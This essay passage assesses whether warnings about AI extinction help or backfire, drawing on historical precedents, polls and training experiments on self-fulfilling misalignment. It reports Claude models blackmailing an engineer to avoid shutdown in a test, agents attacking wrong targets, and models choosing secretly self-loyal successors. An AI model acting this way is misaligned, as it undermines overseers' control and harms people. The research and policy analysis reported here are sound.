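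Coxon's resignation probably affected the timing of AI companies' new openness. Several rival executives endorsed a slowdown within days, after years of discussing the danger without slowing down. But some of the openness would have come without the resignation, since METR had begun examining Anthropic's data in mid-August, and OpenAI's long policy post and Amodei's essay may already have been in preparation.

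Politicians had other reasons to respond. AI companies were building data centres in small towns across the United States, and people in both parties were angry about water supplies, lost farmland and rising electricity bills. Former president Barack Obama advised Democrats to campaign on AI, mentioning children and jobs as well as safety. Trump kept supporting data centres while candidates from both parties avoided them. He signed the accord with the companies five weeks before the election, when he had good reason to reassure voters.

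Anger about data centres could slow AI if towns refuse to permit the buildings where companies train models, even if nobody involved is worried about extinction. In that case, the warnings would deserve little of the credit. The talks with China also have an ordinary explanation, which is that the two governments were trying to repair their relations and found it easier to agree on a line for reporting accidents than on chips.

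The earlier warnings probably did more by preparing people to respond. When the agents at OpenAI attacked the wrong targets, METR already existed and knew how to investigate, California had an incident-reporting law, and activists had spent years drafting proposals. Without that work, many people might have treated the episode as an ordinary security failure at one company. The CFC warning had similarly prepared chemists for the ozone hole.

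Someone who thinks warnings help would count the California law, the government testing institutes, the embedded evaluators and Anthropic's delay as gains, and would add that none was likely in 2022. A sceptic would point to the unheeded 2023 letter, the lack of a federal law, and METR's finding that development had sped up. A harsher sceptic would also point to Trump's answer that AI's power is the reason to race.

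Nobody has yet shown that any leading company is improving its models more slowly than before, so the evidence so far favours those who doubt that warnings slow AI. Warnings do seem to have increased oversight, since outsiders can now see more of what the companies do, and the companies have stopped work when they judged that something had gone wrong. Whether Anthropic's delay slows its progress will become clearer only if METR or another evaluator repeats the measurement in 2027.

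## Experiments on how people and AI models respond to AI warnings

Researchers can show a warning about AI to some people and not to others, then compare the two groups' views. Because language models learn from what people publish, including warnings about AI, researchers can also train copies of a model on different text about AI. They can't repeat September 2026 without the warnings to see whether AI companies would have behaved differently.

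### Fear works better with something to do

Psychologists call a message that tries to persuade people by frightening them a fear appeal. Most of the research concerns health. The largest review, by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues in 2015, combined 248 samples with about 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals had a modest effect, moving attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the message recommended. About 58 percent of the time, a randomly chosen person who had received the frightening message would score higher than one who had not.

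Fear appeals work better when they name something the audience can do. *Misinformation lingers in memory*, a paper on vaccination messages, reports that they also seem to work better for a single action, such as getting a vaccine, than for a habit people have to keep up. Fear appeals can backfire, too. In one experiment the paper describes, pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

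Warnings also change attitudes more easily than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and in that study adding a fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

The CFC warning met these conditions well, because a worried shopper could buy a different deodorant the same day. People who warn that AI may kill everyone usually ask for a law or a treaty, which few listeners can do much about. If the health research applies to AI, such warnings should produce more worry than action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that this has happened. They say talk of extinction has not led to sustained campaigning, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They also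 say concern rises more when messages mention jobs, relationships or mental health. But people who became more concerned about jobs would not necessarily support the rules that would prevent an extinction.

### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Critics often object that AI warnings distract from harm AI is already doing, such as repeating racial bias from its training data. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that makes this objection: "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

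*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Those who read the catastrophe headlines became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

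With that many participants, a large distraction effect would have shown up. But reading a few headlines once is very different from following years of news coverage. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that even if extinction stories do not distract individual readers, they could still affect which subjects politicians discuss and which research gets money. Newspaper space and foundation budgets are limited, so attention and funding for extinction risks could leave less for other issues.

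### Before and after a talk at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event.

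Survey respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 percent, which overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one range. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of people gave the same answer both times.

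Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Two people are too few to show that experts found the talk unconvincing, but the pattern suggests that a warning has the most influence on people hearing it for the first time.

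The survey has several weaknesses, most of which Kestin and Soares acknowledge:

- The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Even beforehand, 93 percent agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority.
- About 180 people attended, so half the audience is missing from the comparison.
- There was no control group of similar people who heard a different talk.
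- People answered straight after listening to Soares, when they may have felt some pressure to agree. Nobody asked them again weeks later.
- Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers.

The result still suggests that an hour of argument can move some people's estimates. But it is poor evidence of how the public would react, and it cannot show whether the new estimates were more accurate. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5 percent.

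### What polls and experiments leave out

In a Quinnipiac poll in September 2026, 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. An AP-NORC poll published on 8 October found that 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly.

The polls cannot show how much of this worry came from warnings, because people had also read about runaway AI agents, and some had a data centre planned for their town. Many people were already worried in July 2023, when YouGov asked 1,001 American voters about the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and 70 percent agreed with it. The three polls used different questions, so comparing them does not show whether concern has grown.

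None of these studies measured whether a belief about extinction changes policy. A voter can call AI a global priority and still choose a candidate because of electricity bills. Researchers could brief randomly chosen legislators on the danger and compare their later votes with other legislators' votes, but no one seems to have published such an experiment on AI extinction.

No experiment seems to have tested whether warnings start AI races. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment. It offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the money and the faster development then made more people afraid. This explanation fits the years after 2022 better than it fits the founding of OpenAI, which fear of superintelligence helped bring about.

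### Despair and violence

Telling people that everyone may soon die could make some of them give up and others turn violent. The evidence on despair is limited. *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, a questionnaire study from Saudi Arabia, found that people reported anxiety, a sense of emptiness and guilt over possible AI catastrophes. But it did not compare people who had heard warnings with people who had not, so warnings may not have caused these feelings.

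There are individual cases of violence. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Abrams (2026) reports in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that the suspect had earlier told podcast journalists that AI would probably end the human race, and that his manifesto listed AI executives to kill. Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, also cites the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity.

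The podcast interview is fairly good evidence of motive, because it took place before the attack. It does not show which warnings influenced the suspect, or whether he would otherwise have found another cause. Apocalyptic belief is also too common to explain violence by itself. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans believed they were living in the end times, and very few people with that belief commit violence.

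But a warning that reaches hundreds of millions of people can do harm even if it affects only a few of them this way. Abrams wants AI leaders to be open about the risks while avoiding doom-laden language. This seems sensible, though nobody has tested whether calmer wording prevents attacks. The research on fear appeals suggests also giving frightened people something lawful and useful to do.

### How a warning could teach a model to misbehave

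A language model is first trained to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. To do this well, it has to learn how different kinds of characters usually behave. Developers then train it to act as a helpful assistant, a stage called post-training. In situations that post-training did not cover, the model may fall back on what its original training text suggests an AI would do.

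Much of that text, including both science fiction and serious warnings, describes AI that lies to its makers or tries to avoid being switched off. If a model learns from it to act against its developers' intentions, the result is called self-fulfilling misalignment. The model would only need to have learned a pattern, whereas the depositors in Merton's parable had to believe the rumour about their bank. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who has written about the idea, told Transformer in *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* that it was still "pretty hypothetical", although he thought the mechanism was probably real.

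Anthropic has blamed this mechanism for the behaviour of its Claude models in a fictional test scenario, where they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as tracing the behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

The evidence for this is indirect. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains that Claude's safety training at the time consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, whereas in the test the model was acting on its own with software tools. Claude also behaved worse in one test when the AI in the story wasn't named Claude. Both facts suggest that the model was falling back on general expectations about AI, but they don't show whether those expectations came from novels, warnings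 or something else.

### Training models on good and bad AI

The most direct test came in January 2026. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four models that differed mainly in their training text about AI. The first was trained on ordinary internet text. For the second, a filter removed most discussion of AI, along with stories about villainous machines, or about 9 percent of the documents. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems faced a serious choice. The AI behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

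Each model then answered 4,174 two-choice questions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The misalignment score is the share of questions on which the model picked the bad option. To reduce flukes, the researchers varied the prompts' wording and the order of the answers.

Another AI model wrote the questions from published material about AI safety. Of these, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts, and the artificial documents covered the same situations. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they are the better test of whether the lesson carried over to other situations.

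| What the model read | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. Extra bad examples added only six points on the questions they matched and nothing on the others. Random answers would score 50 percent, so the models that scored 45 and 51 percent had little overall preference either way. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that good examples help than that bad ones do harm.

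The filtered model is the most relevant to real warnings, because the filter removed text that people had written. Its lower scores suggest that ordinary writing about AI does some harm. But the filter removed novels, news and general discussion of AI along with the warnings, so the 14-point difference on article questions is not due to warnings alone.

Post-training reduced the differences between the models but did not remove them. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose badly 34 percent of the time and the model trained on good examples 9 percent, a gap of 25 points, down from 36. The model trained on extra bad examples ended up behaving better than the ordinary one, perhaps because it is easier to train a model out of behaviour it already recognises.

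All four models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters each (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), and performed about as well as models from 2023. They could not carry out long tasks with tools, so the researchers could measure only which answers they picked, not what they would do. The models were also not trained with the reinforcement learning that companies now use heavily. Because training is expensive, the researchers did only one training run for each kind of text.

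### Larger models give mixed results

In March 2026, OpenAI repeated part of the experiment on a model the size of o4-mini, one of its 2025 products. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, Tomek Korbak and colleagues describe training one copy of the model on 230,000 of Tice's good documents, another on 230,000 of the bad ones, and a third on neither. They did this during midtraining, the stage between the model's first stage of training and its later training in reasoning.

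On Tice's questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though their scores were closer together. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on good documents and the copy trained on bad ones behaved about equally well, and often better than the copy trained on neither. When the models worked as agents, carrying out tasks on their own, their average scores did not differ significantly. Korbak and colleagues suggest that training on text about misbehaviour of any kind may make it easier for a model to learn to avoid it, in which case some warnings could improve how models behave.

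Anthropic got better results from good examples. Kutasov and colleagues gave a model stories about admirable AI and documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The rate of blackmail in their test fell from 65 to 19 percent. In other experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning. These results do not prove that frightening stories caused the blackmail, since good stories might reduce it whatever its cause.

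The two companies used different documents, models and tests, which may explain the disagreement. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found another possible reason. They trained models with up to 110 billion parameters on documents about an invented world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. Some models got documents in which the clerks follow a fair-minded charter, and others got documents in which the clerks pick the cheapest crew. The researchers then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both rules gave the same answer.

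When the two rules later conflicted, a model that had been given text about the charter followed it 90 percent of the time. The researchers then changed 164 of the training examples, or 2 percent, to favour the cheapest crew and repeated the training. The resulting model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, although its answers to questions about the charter still endorsed it.

This weakens the hope that uplifting stories will keep a powerful AI safe. It also makes frightening stories look less dangerous, because if a little later training can override good lessons, it can probably override bad ones too. The danger is greater if the later training rewards misbehaviour.

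### Remedies other than silence

Some people have asked the AI Futures Project, which wrote the catastrophe scenario *AI 2027*, to stop publishing such stories in case AI models learn from them. One of Tice's test questions is based on a passage from *AI 2027*. The group's reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, written before Tice's results, argues that one more story would add very little to what is already out there and that post-training matters more. It cites an earlier Anthropic experiment in which training a model on text about Claude cheating on tasks made the model more likely to cheat, but ordinary post-training mostly removed the tendency.

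The group has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its point about scale is sound. Suppose that safety warnings made up a tenth of the AI text that Tice's filter removed, and that every page did equal harm. If no one had written those warnings, the ordinary model's score on the article questions would have fallen from 45 to 43.6 percent. Adding good examples lowered it to 9 percent. The one-tenth share is invented, but silence would have to lower the score far more than this to match the effect of adding good examples.

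Silence also requires thousands of writers to cooperate, while a developer can change its own training data without asking anyone. It has several options:

- **Filtering** keeps chosen text away from the model while people can still read it. In Tice's experiment it helped less than adding good examples. It may also miss a lot, because *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that AI assistants can pick up traits from human characters in stories if they resemble those characters.
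- **Adding good examples** cost Tice's models 2 to 4 percentage points on general ability tests. It is unclear when to add them. Tice and colleagues found that adding them near the end worked almost as well as using them throughout. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short moral comments into about a tenth of a model's reading, and this improved its choices in unfamiliar dilemmas only if the comments were there from the start.
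- **Labelling bad behaviour** teaches a model that such behaviour belongs only in a special setting. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried this before training a model on harmful advice. It cut the rate of such advice in ordinary use from 49 to 21 percent in a model with 120 billion parameters, but did not work reliably in a smaller and a larger one. Simply telling the model during the harmful training that it was supposed to give bad advice worked better.
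- **Better post-training** covers the situations where a model would otherwise fall back on old stories. Kutasov and colleagues almost eliminated misbehaviour in their tests by training a model on conversations in which it gave people thoughtful advice about ethical dilemmas.

Developers need good post-training whether or not anyone publishes warnings, and the other methods can add to it. None of these methods can guarantee that a powerful model will behave well. Withholding warnings would not guarantee it either, and the public and lawmakers would know less about the danger.

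Some material deserves special care. Tice and colleagues note that detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help a model tell when someone is watching. One expert consulted by the AI Futures Project worried more about papers describing how a named model misbehaved, because its successors might identify with it. Researchers can still publish such work for others to check, as long as developers keep it out of the training data.

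## What the cases have in common, and what that means for AI warnings

Experiments can measure how a warning changes opinions, but only real cases can show whether warnings prevent disasters. Six features might explain why some warnings did better than others:

| Warning | Who wants the dangerous thing? | Who has to act? | Remedy at the time | How specific? | Date or visible sign | Can others check? | Result |
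|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Governments | A few laboratories, later two governments | None ready | Fairly | None | Hardly | 1939 letter helped start a programme; 1945 warnings failed |
| CFCs | Makers and users, but nobody wanted the damage | A few producers, most governments | For sprays; other uses took years | Very | Ozone hole, from 1985 | Mostly | Near-total ban |
| Nuclear winter | Governments wanted the weapons, not the winter | Two governments | None they would accept | Very, but partly wrong | None short of war | Partly | Disputed, probably small |
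| Y2K | Nobody | Millions of owners | Yes | Very for software, poor for chips | 1 January 2000 | Yes, by testing | Useful repairs, much waste |
| Germ weapons, 1990s | A few states and terrorists | Governments | Partial | Often exaggerated | None | Hardly | Better preparation, but al-Qaeda took notice |
| Software flaws | Attackers | Vendors, then users | A patch | Very, after a delay | Disclosure deadline | Yes | Faster patches, more attacks |
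| Mirror bacteria | A few researchers | One small field | Not building them | Very about the harm | None | With difficulty | Research has stopped so far |
| AI | Companies, governments, criminals | A few companies, at least two governments | None proven | Mostly general | Incidents, but no date | Partly | More oversight and more rivals, no proven slowdown |

### Which features matter

A warning is most likely to do harm when somebody wants the dangerous thing. Governments wanted the bomb, al-Qaeda wanted germ weapons, hackers want software flaws and companies want powerful AI. In each case a warning or disclosure seems to have encouraged somebody. Nuclear winter is the exception. Nobody wanted it, because the smoke would have ruined an attacker's own harvests. But people sometimes give up things they want. Governments banned CFCs while companies were still making money from them.

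Whether people act on a warning depends little on how many of them have to cooperate and more on whether each gains by acting alone. Millions of organisations repaired their software before 2000, while two governments did little about nuclear winter. A company that fixed its payroll software could pay its staff whatever other companies did, and the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had. Szilard's plan for secrecy collapsed when one laboratory refused to join. Mirror bacteria are an exception, because researchers have held back even though one laboratory could undo everyone else's restraint. They have probably done so because the organism is years away and few of them had much to lose.

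Having a remedy available made the warnings about spray cans, business software and security flaws more effective, and the lack of one weakened the warnings about nuclear weapons. But a remedy can come after the warning. DuPont had no substitute ready for most uses of CFCs until the prospect of a ban made one worth developing.

Specific warnings did well when other people could check them and badly when the details were wrong. Molina and Rowland named the chemicals and the reactions, and other chemists confirmed them. Sagan's claim about a 100-megaton war and Cohen's bag of sugar were just as specific, but both were exaggerated.

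Warnings did not always need a fixed date or a visible sign of danger to work. The American ban on CFC sprays came seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole, and the mirror bacteria warning stopped research without any visible sign. The hole mattered later, when governments had to give up uses of CFCs that were harder to replace. The fixed date of Y2K prompted people to act, but it also rushed some of them into needless checks of devices such as microwave ovens.

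Checking matters most when someone gains by cheating. Companies fixing their own computers for Y2K had no reason to cheat. Under treaties, some did: air measurements exposed illegal CFC-11 emissions from China, and the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme under a treaty with no inspections.

Seven past cases are too few to separate the effects of six features, and anyone who looks hard enough will find a combination of features that fits them all. The cases are also famous, which makes them unrepresentative. Still, in the cases that went best, the people who could reduce the danger lost little by doing so, or gained from it regardless of what others did.

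### Larger collections of warnings

Critics of regulation have compiled long lists of supposed false alarms. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner checked 88 cases from such lists, mostly about health and the environment. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the hazard and later evidence showed, with at least 67 percent confidence, that it did not pose the suspected risk.

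Only four cases passed: a vaccination campaign against swine flu, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American limits on irradiating food, and extra maize planted for fear of a crop disease. Hansen and Tickner judged 28 of the others to be real dangers, including the destruction of the ozone layer, and 32 undecided. In the remaining 24, governments had not regulated, the critics had looked at only part of the risk, or the remedy had dangers of its own.

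This result is striking because critics had picked the cases as examples of overreaction. But the definition leaves out alarms that frightened the public without leading to regulation. For example, many British parents refused the MMR vaccine after a small study suggested a link with autism, although health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner put 11 cases in this category. If all 11 were false alarms, including them would give 28 real dangers and 15 false alarms, a ratio of less than two to one instead of seven to one.

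Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, raises the more basic objection that some of their criteria can count a danger as real when nobody has shown any harm, for example by treating deliberately cautious official assumptions as facts.

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used a better sample. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he took 31 public controversies about technology from 1948 to 1971, which another researcher had collected in the 1970s, and checked how they turned out. Eighteen of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. Warnings that began with ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more often than those from government agents or campaign groups. Warnings promoted with unusual publicity efforts were neither more nor less likely to be true, so complaints that AI warnings are hype are weak evidence of whether the warnings are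 true.

AI warnings get a mixed result on Mazur's test. Hinton is a distinguished scientist, but much of the early alarm came from Yudkowsky, who is self-taught, and from nonprofits that resemble campaign groups. The test is also far from certain, since Rachel Carson was not working at a research institution when she wrote *Silent Spring*, which warned about the pesticide DDT.

Richard Clarke, a former chief counter-terrorism adviser on the US National Security Council, and R. P. Eddy instead studied disasters that somebody had correctly predicted, such as the flooding of New Orleans in 2005. *Warnings* (Garber, 2017), a review of their book of the same name, describes their "Cassandra coefficient", a set of 24 factors for spotting warnings that deserve attention. Some of the factors are reasons officials ignore a good warning: no similar disaster has happened before, nobody is clearly responsible,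 or the person giving the warning is unpleasant. At an event covered in MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke said that a real Cassandra is a recognised expert who works from data and asks other experts to prove the warning wrong.

All seven of the book's past cases were accurate warnings, as Shelf Awareness' *Warnings* (2017) notes, so they cannot show how often false alarms have the same features. A cult leader, for example, may also be unpleasant and predict something that has never happened. In *Book review*, an investor tried the coefficient on warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, one of the book's own cases, and found that it would have given them fairly low priority. The reviewer added that thousands of people predict trouble at particular companies, and the few who are right look much like the rest.

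Clarke and Eddy include AI among seven current warnings that they think deserve attention. Their list is a reasonable guide to why officials might ignore a true warning about AI, but it cannot show that a given warning is true.

### Where AI fits

A few companies lead AI development, much as a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments know whom to negotiate with. But CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, while AI is almost the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. Giving up CFCs also didn't put a country at a military disadvantage.

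As a prize, AI is more like the atomic bomb. The important difference is that an AI that escaped control would threaten its owner too, whereas a bomb explodes where its owner sends it. The online essay *Warning shots* argues that politicians who understood this would treat AI as seriously as a possible war with a rival power, because their own lives would be at stake. Nuclear winter is a discouraging precedent, because it also threatened leaders, yet Reagan used it to argue for missile defence. Leaders would also have to believe that control of an AI could fail.

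AI resembles biology in the number of people who might misuse it. A company can monitor and block users of a model it runs itself, which nobody can do with a germ, but it loses that control once people can download the model.

People also disagree about how dangerous AI is, as they did about Y2K. Programmers could settle much of the Y2K argument by testing their software. But nobody can test a superintelligence without building one, and tests on weaker models may not show what a stronger one would do.

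The ozone treaty is too hopeful a model for AI, mainly because AI has no proven remedy and the potential rewards are so large. A warning about AI will probably remove a smaller share of the risk and is more likely to add to it. But the added risk has changed over time. In 2010 or 2015, a vivid account of superintelligence could reach an ambitious investor who had never taken the idea seriously. By late 2026, the American and Chinese governments were already competing over AI, so rivals would learn almost nothing from another general warning. A claim that a particular method will soon give its owner a decisive advantage could still speed them up.

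### Choosing how to warn

A private warning isn't always safer than a public one. Einstein's letter helped start a weapons programme, and officials could ignore the private warnings of 1945 without explaining themselves. Privacy works best for a limited time and a clear purpose, such as letting a vendor write a patch or letting immunologists look for mistakes in the case against mirror bacteria. Someone who finds that an AI model can break into banks should first tell the developer and the banks, and give them a deadline to fix the problem before the warning goes public. Warnings meant to bring about a law need to be public, because passing one takes public support.

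How much detail a warning should give depends on what people disagree about. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used AI models to break down arguments from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. It compared 87 optimistic conclusions about extinction with 106 pessimistic ones and found that the two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and what would cause what. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both considered extinction unacceptable but disagreed about how quickly AI would become capable and whether people could recover from its failures.

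Podcast guests are not the general public, but this suggests that few doubters will be persuaded by hearing again how terrible extinction would be. They need to hear why control might fail and what evidence would show it. Speakers in the study left about a third of their causal claims unstated. People who warn about AI can state those claims without publishing anything that helps someone build a more powerful model, just as the mirror bacteria scientists described the harm in more detail than how to make the bacteria.

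Research on fear appeals suggests that a warning should also give its audience something they can do. Clarke adds that officials resist a warning when they dislike the remedy, such as higher taxes or more regulation. People giving warnings can get around this by asking for preparation that can be used later or abandoned with little loss. In 1976, American officials feared a repeat of the 1918 flu after a dozen soldiers at a New Jersey base fell ill. A member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making a vaccine and storing it until a pandemic looked more likely, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. The government instead set out to vaccinate everyone. It reached 40 million people, and the vaccinations caused some deaths, but no epidemic came.

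For AI, the equivalent of a stored vaccine would be inspectors, tested ways of shutting systems down, and an agreement among companies on what would make them all stop. These would be useful even if the worst predictions were wrong, though officials would still have to decide when to use them.

Numbers help if they show how large and how uncertain a danger is. The National Academy's first estimate of ozone loss came with a wide range, which left room for the later revisions. A probability of extinction from AI comes mostly from judgement rather than measurement, so "20 percent" sounds more scientific than it is when given alone. Someone who gives such a figure should say what period it covers, what it assumes about regulation, and what would change it.

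Insiders know more than outsiders, but they may own shares or want rules that suit their employer. Outsiders can speak more freely but are easier to dismiss, as Szilard found in 1939. An independent team with an employee's access has the advantages of both if it can publish its findings. METR had that access at Anthropic but could not publish everything.

### Silence or volume

The best argument for staying silent is that a warning can start something nobody can stop. A book review in *Transformer* describes how Yudkowsky's warnings about AI's power proved "not just alarming, but intoxicating" to people who went on to build it. The warnings gave builders a goal but offered no fix, since nobody knew how to make a superintelligence safe. Nobody has yet shown that the warnings slowed a leading company. A cautious person might have kept quiet, worked on the technical problem and waited until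 there was something useful to ask for.

The argument for silence was strong when hardly anyone took superintelligence seriously, especially as a reason not to discuss it with rich people looking for projects. It is weak now because companies and governments already know what AI might be worth, and silence would mainly leave the subject to people selling AI.

The case for loud warnings rests on how hard people find it to believe in unfamiliar disasters. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* quotes Yudkowsky and Soares on the *Titanic* and Chernobyl, where people struggled to believe in the disaster even after it had begun. If the first serious loss of control over a superintelligence kills everyone, there will be no equivalent of the ozone hole to convince doubters, so warnings have to convince them beforehand.

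The size of the risk also matters. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20 percent and a public campaign cuts it by a twentieth. That is a reduction of 1 percentage point, ten times the entire risk of the rare deliberate attack in the earlier example. These figures are invented, and someone who puts the chance at one in a million will reach a very different answer. But for anyone who thinks the risk is high, a campaign can be worthwhile even if it persuades few people and does some harm.

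None of this justifies exaggeration. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) advises against treating doom as inevitable or writing about it in quasi-religious language. He recommends admitting uncertainty and asking for the lightest rules that would work. He blames the backlash against AI safety on sensational voices in 2023 and 2024. Those voices may have contributed, but commercial interests and rivalry with China would probably have turned politicians towards AI's opportunities anyway. Amodei also runs an AI company, so he has an interest in light rules. Eight months later he asked for a slowdown because he thought the evidence had become stronger, which is at least consistent with his advice.

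*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text each from people who fear extinction, people who want faster development, and critics of AI's present harms. It concludes that all three camps present the course of AI as largely fixed, which narrows the policies that governments consider, and it recommends a more pragmatic approach. One text is weak evidence about a whole camp. The criticism also fits badly with the text on extinction, in which Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, called for governments to stop AI development, because that call makes sense only if people still have a choice. But it's a fair criticism of anyone who tells the public that disaster is certain.

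### The charge of crying wolf

According to Mazur, false alarms waste money, cause needless fear, reduce trust in regulators, and weaken the response to the next danger. Critics say AI warnings are already having these effects, because companies keep releasing new models and the world hasn't ended.

Some critics compare AI with older technologies that frightened people, such as railways and electricity. Victorian doctors worried that train journeys could drive passengers mad, but few people, if any, argued that trains would kill everyone. A list of mistaken fears also proves little by itself, because many of the supposed false alarms that Hansen and Tickner checked were real dangers.

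A more serious accusation is that predictions about AI have already failed. Critics often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first held back in 2019. But the company feared misuse such as fake news, not extinction. The 2023 letter asking for a pause gave no date for a disaster. People can also support a precaution without predicting what will happen otherwise, just as they can buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

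Still, the critics have a point about campaigners who wanted strict limits on models weaker than the ones people now use every day. Warnings without dates can't fail, so they can't earn trust by coming true either. Warners could make smaller predictions that people can check within a year or two, such as what kind of misbehaviour will appear in tests or how fast a certain skill will improve. Amodei's warning that agents might be able to take over much of the internet within 12 months is an example. If that isn't possible by late 2027, people will be right to trust his forecasts less. If companies have prevented it by improving their security, that will be hard to tell because of the preparedness paradox.

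### Waiting for a warning shot

Many people who work on AI policy expect governments to act only after a "warning shot", an incident bad enough to persuade them but not bad enough to end civilisation. *Preparing for a warning shot* explains that governments dislike acting on forecasts, whereas after an incident they can respond to a failure that has already happened.

The historical evidence for this hope is mixed. After the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, governments agreed within five months on treaties about reporting nuclear accidents and helping each other respond. Fallout had crossed borders, its source was clear, and an international nuclear agency was ready to draft the texts. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania seven years earlier led to American reforms but no treaty. A shock can also start a race, as the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite did in 1957.

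*Warning shots for AI existential risk* sets out what an incident would need to do. It would have to come early enough, happen suddenly, make a strong impression, and surprise people who had thought AI was safe. They would have to blame AI and turn against developing it further, and someone would need a policy ready. Few likely incidents meet all these conditions:

- After an AI-assisted pandemic, investigators might never establish that AI was involved. The origin of Covid-19 is still unresolved. Governments might also want more AI to develop vaccines.
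- After a cyberattack on water or power supplies, companies could argue that defenders need better AI. Disruption to daily life seems to impress people more than technical skill does. The 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline caused fuel shortages and panic buying in the United States, while one that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015 made little impression abroad.
- A military success with AI would probably make other armies want it too.

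*Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that any survivable incident would almost certainly come from a fairly weak AI. A company could then claim that a smarter model would not have made the same mistake.

The Hugging Face incident is the closest test so far. It was sudden and plainly involved AI, and it helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown, but it did not produce a law or a treaty. *Warning shots* treats it as evidence that lesser incidents and public statements can draw enough attention without a disaster. A reader replied that most people's beliefs about AI are emotional, so they need something vivid to persuade them, though a realistic story might be enough. Both could be right, since executives and officials who already understood the danger needed much less persuading than voters would.

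Hoping for a disaster is also a bad plan. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* calls it callous and points out that people learn from an incident only if they already have some idea of what it means, as chemists did when the ozone hole appeared. For AI, similar preparation would mean agreeing on which incidents companies must report, who investigates them, and which findings would require a company to stop training.
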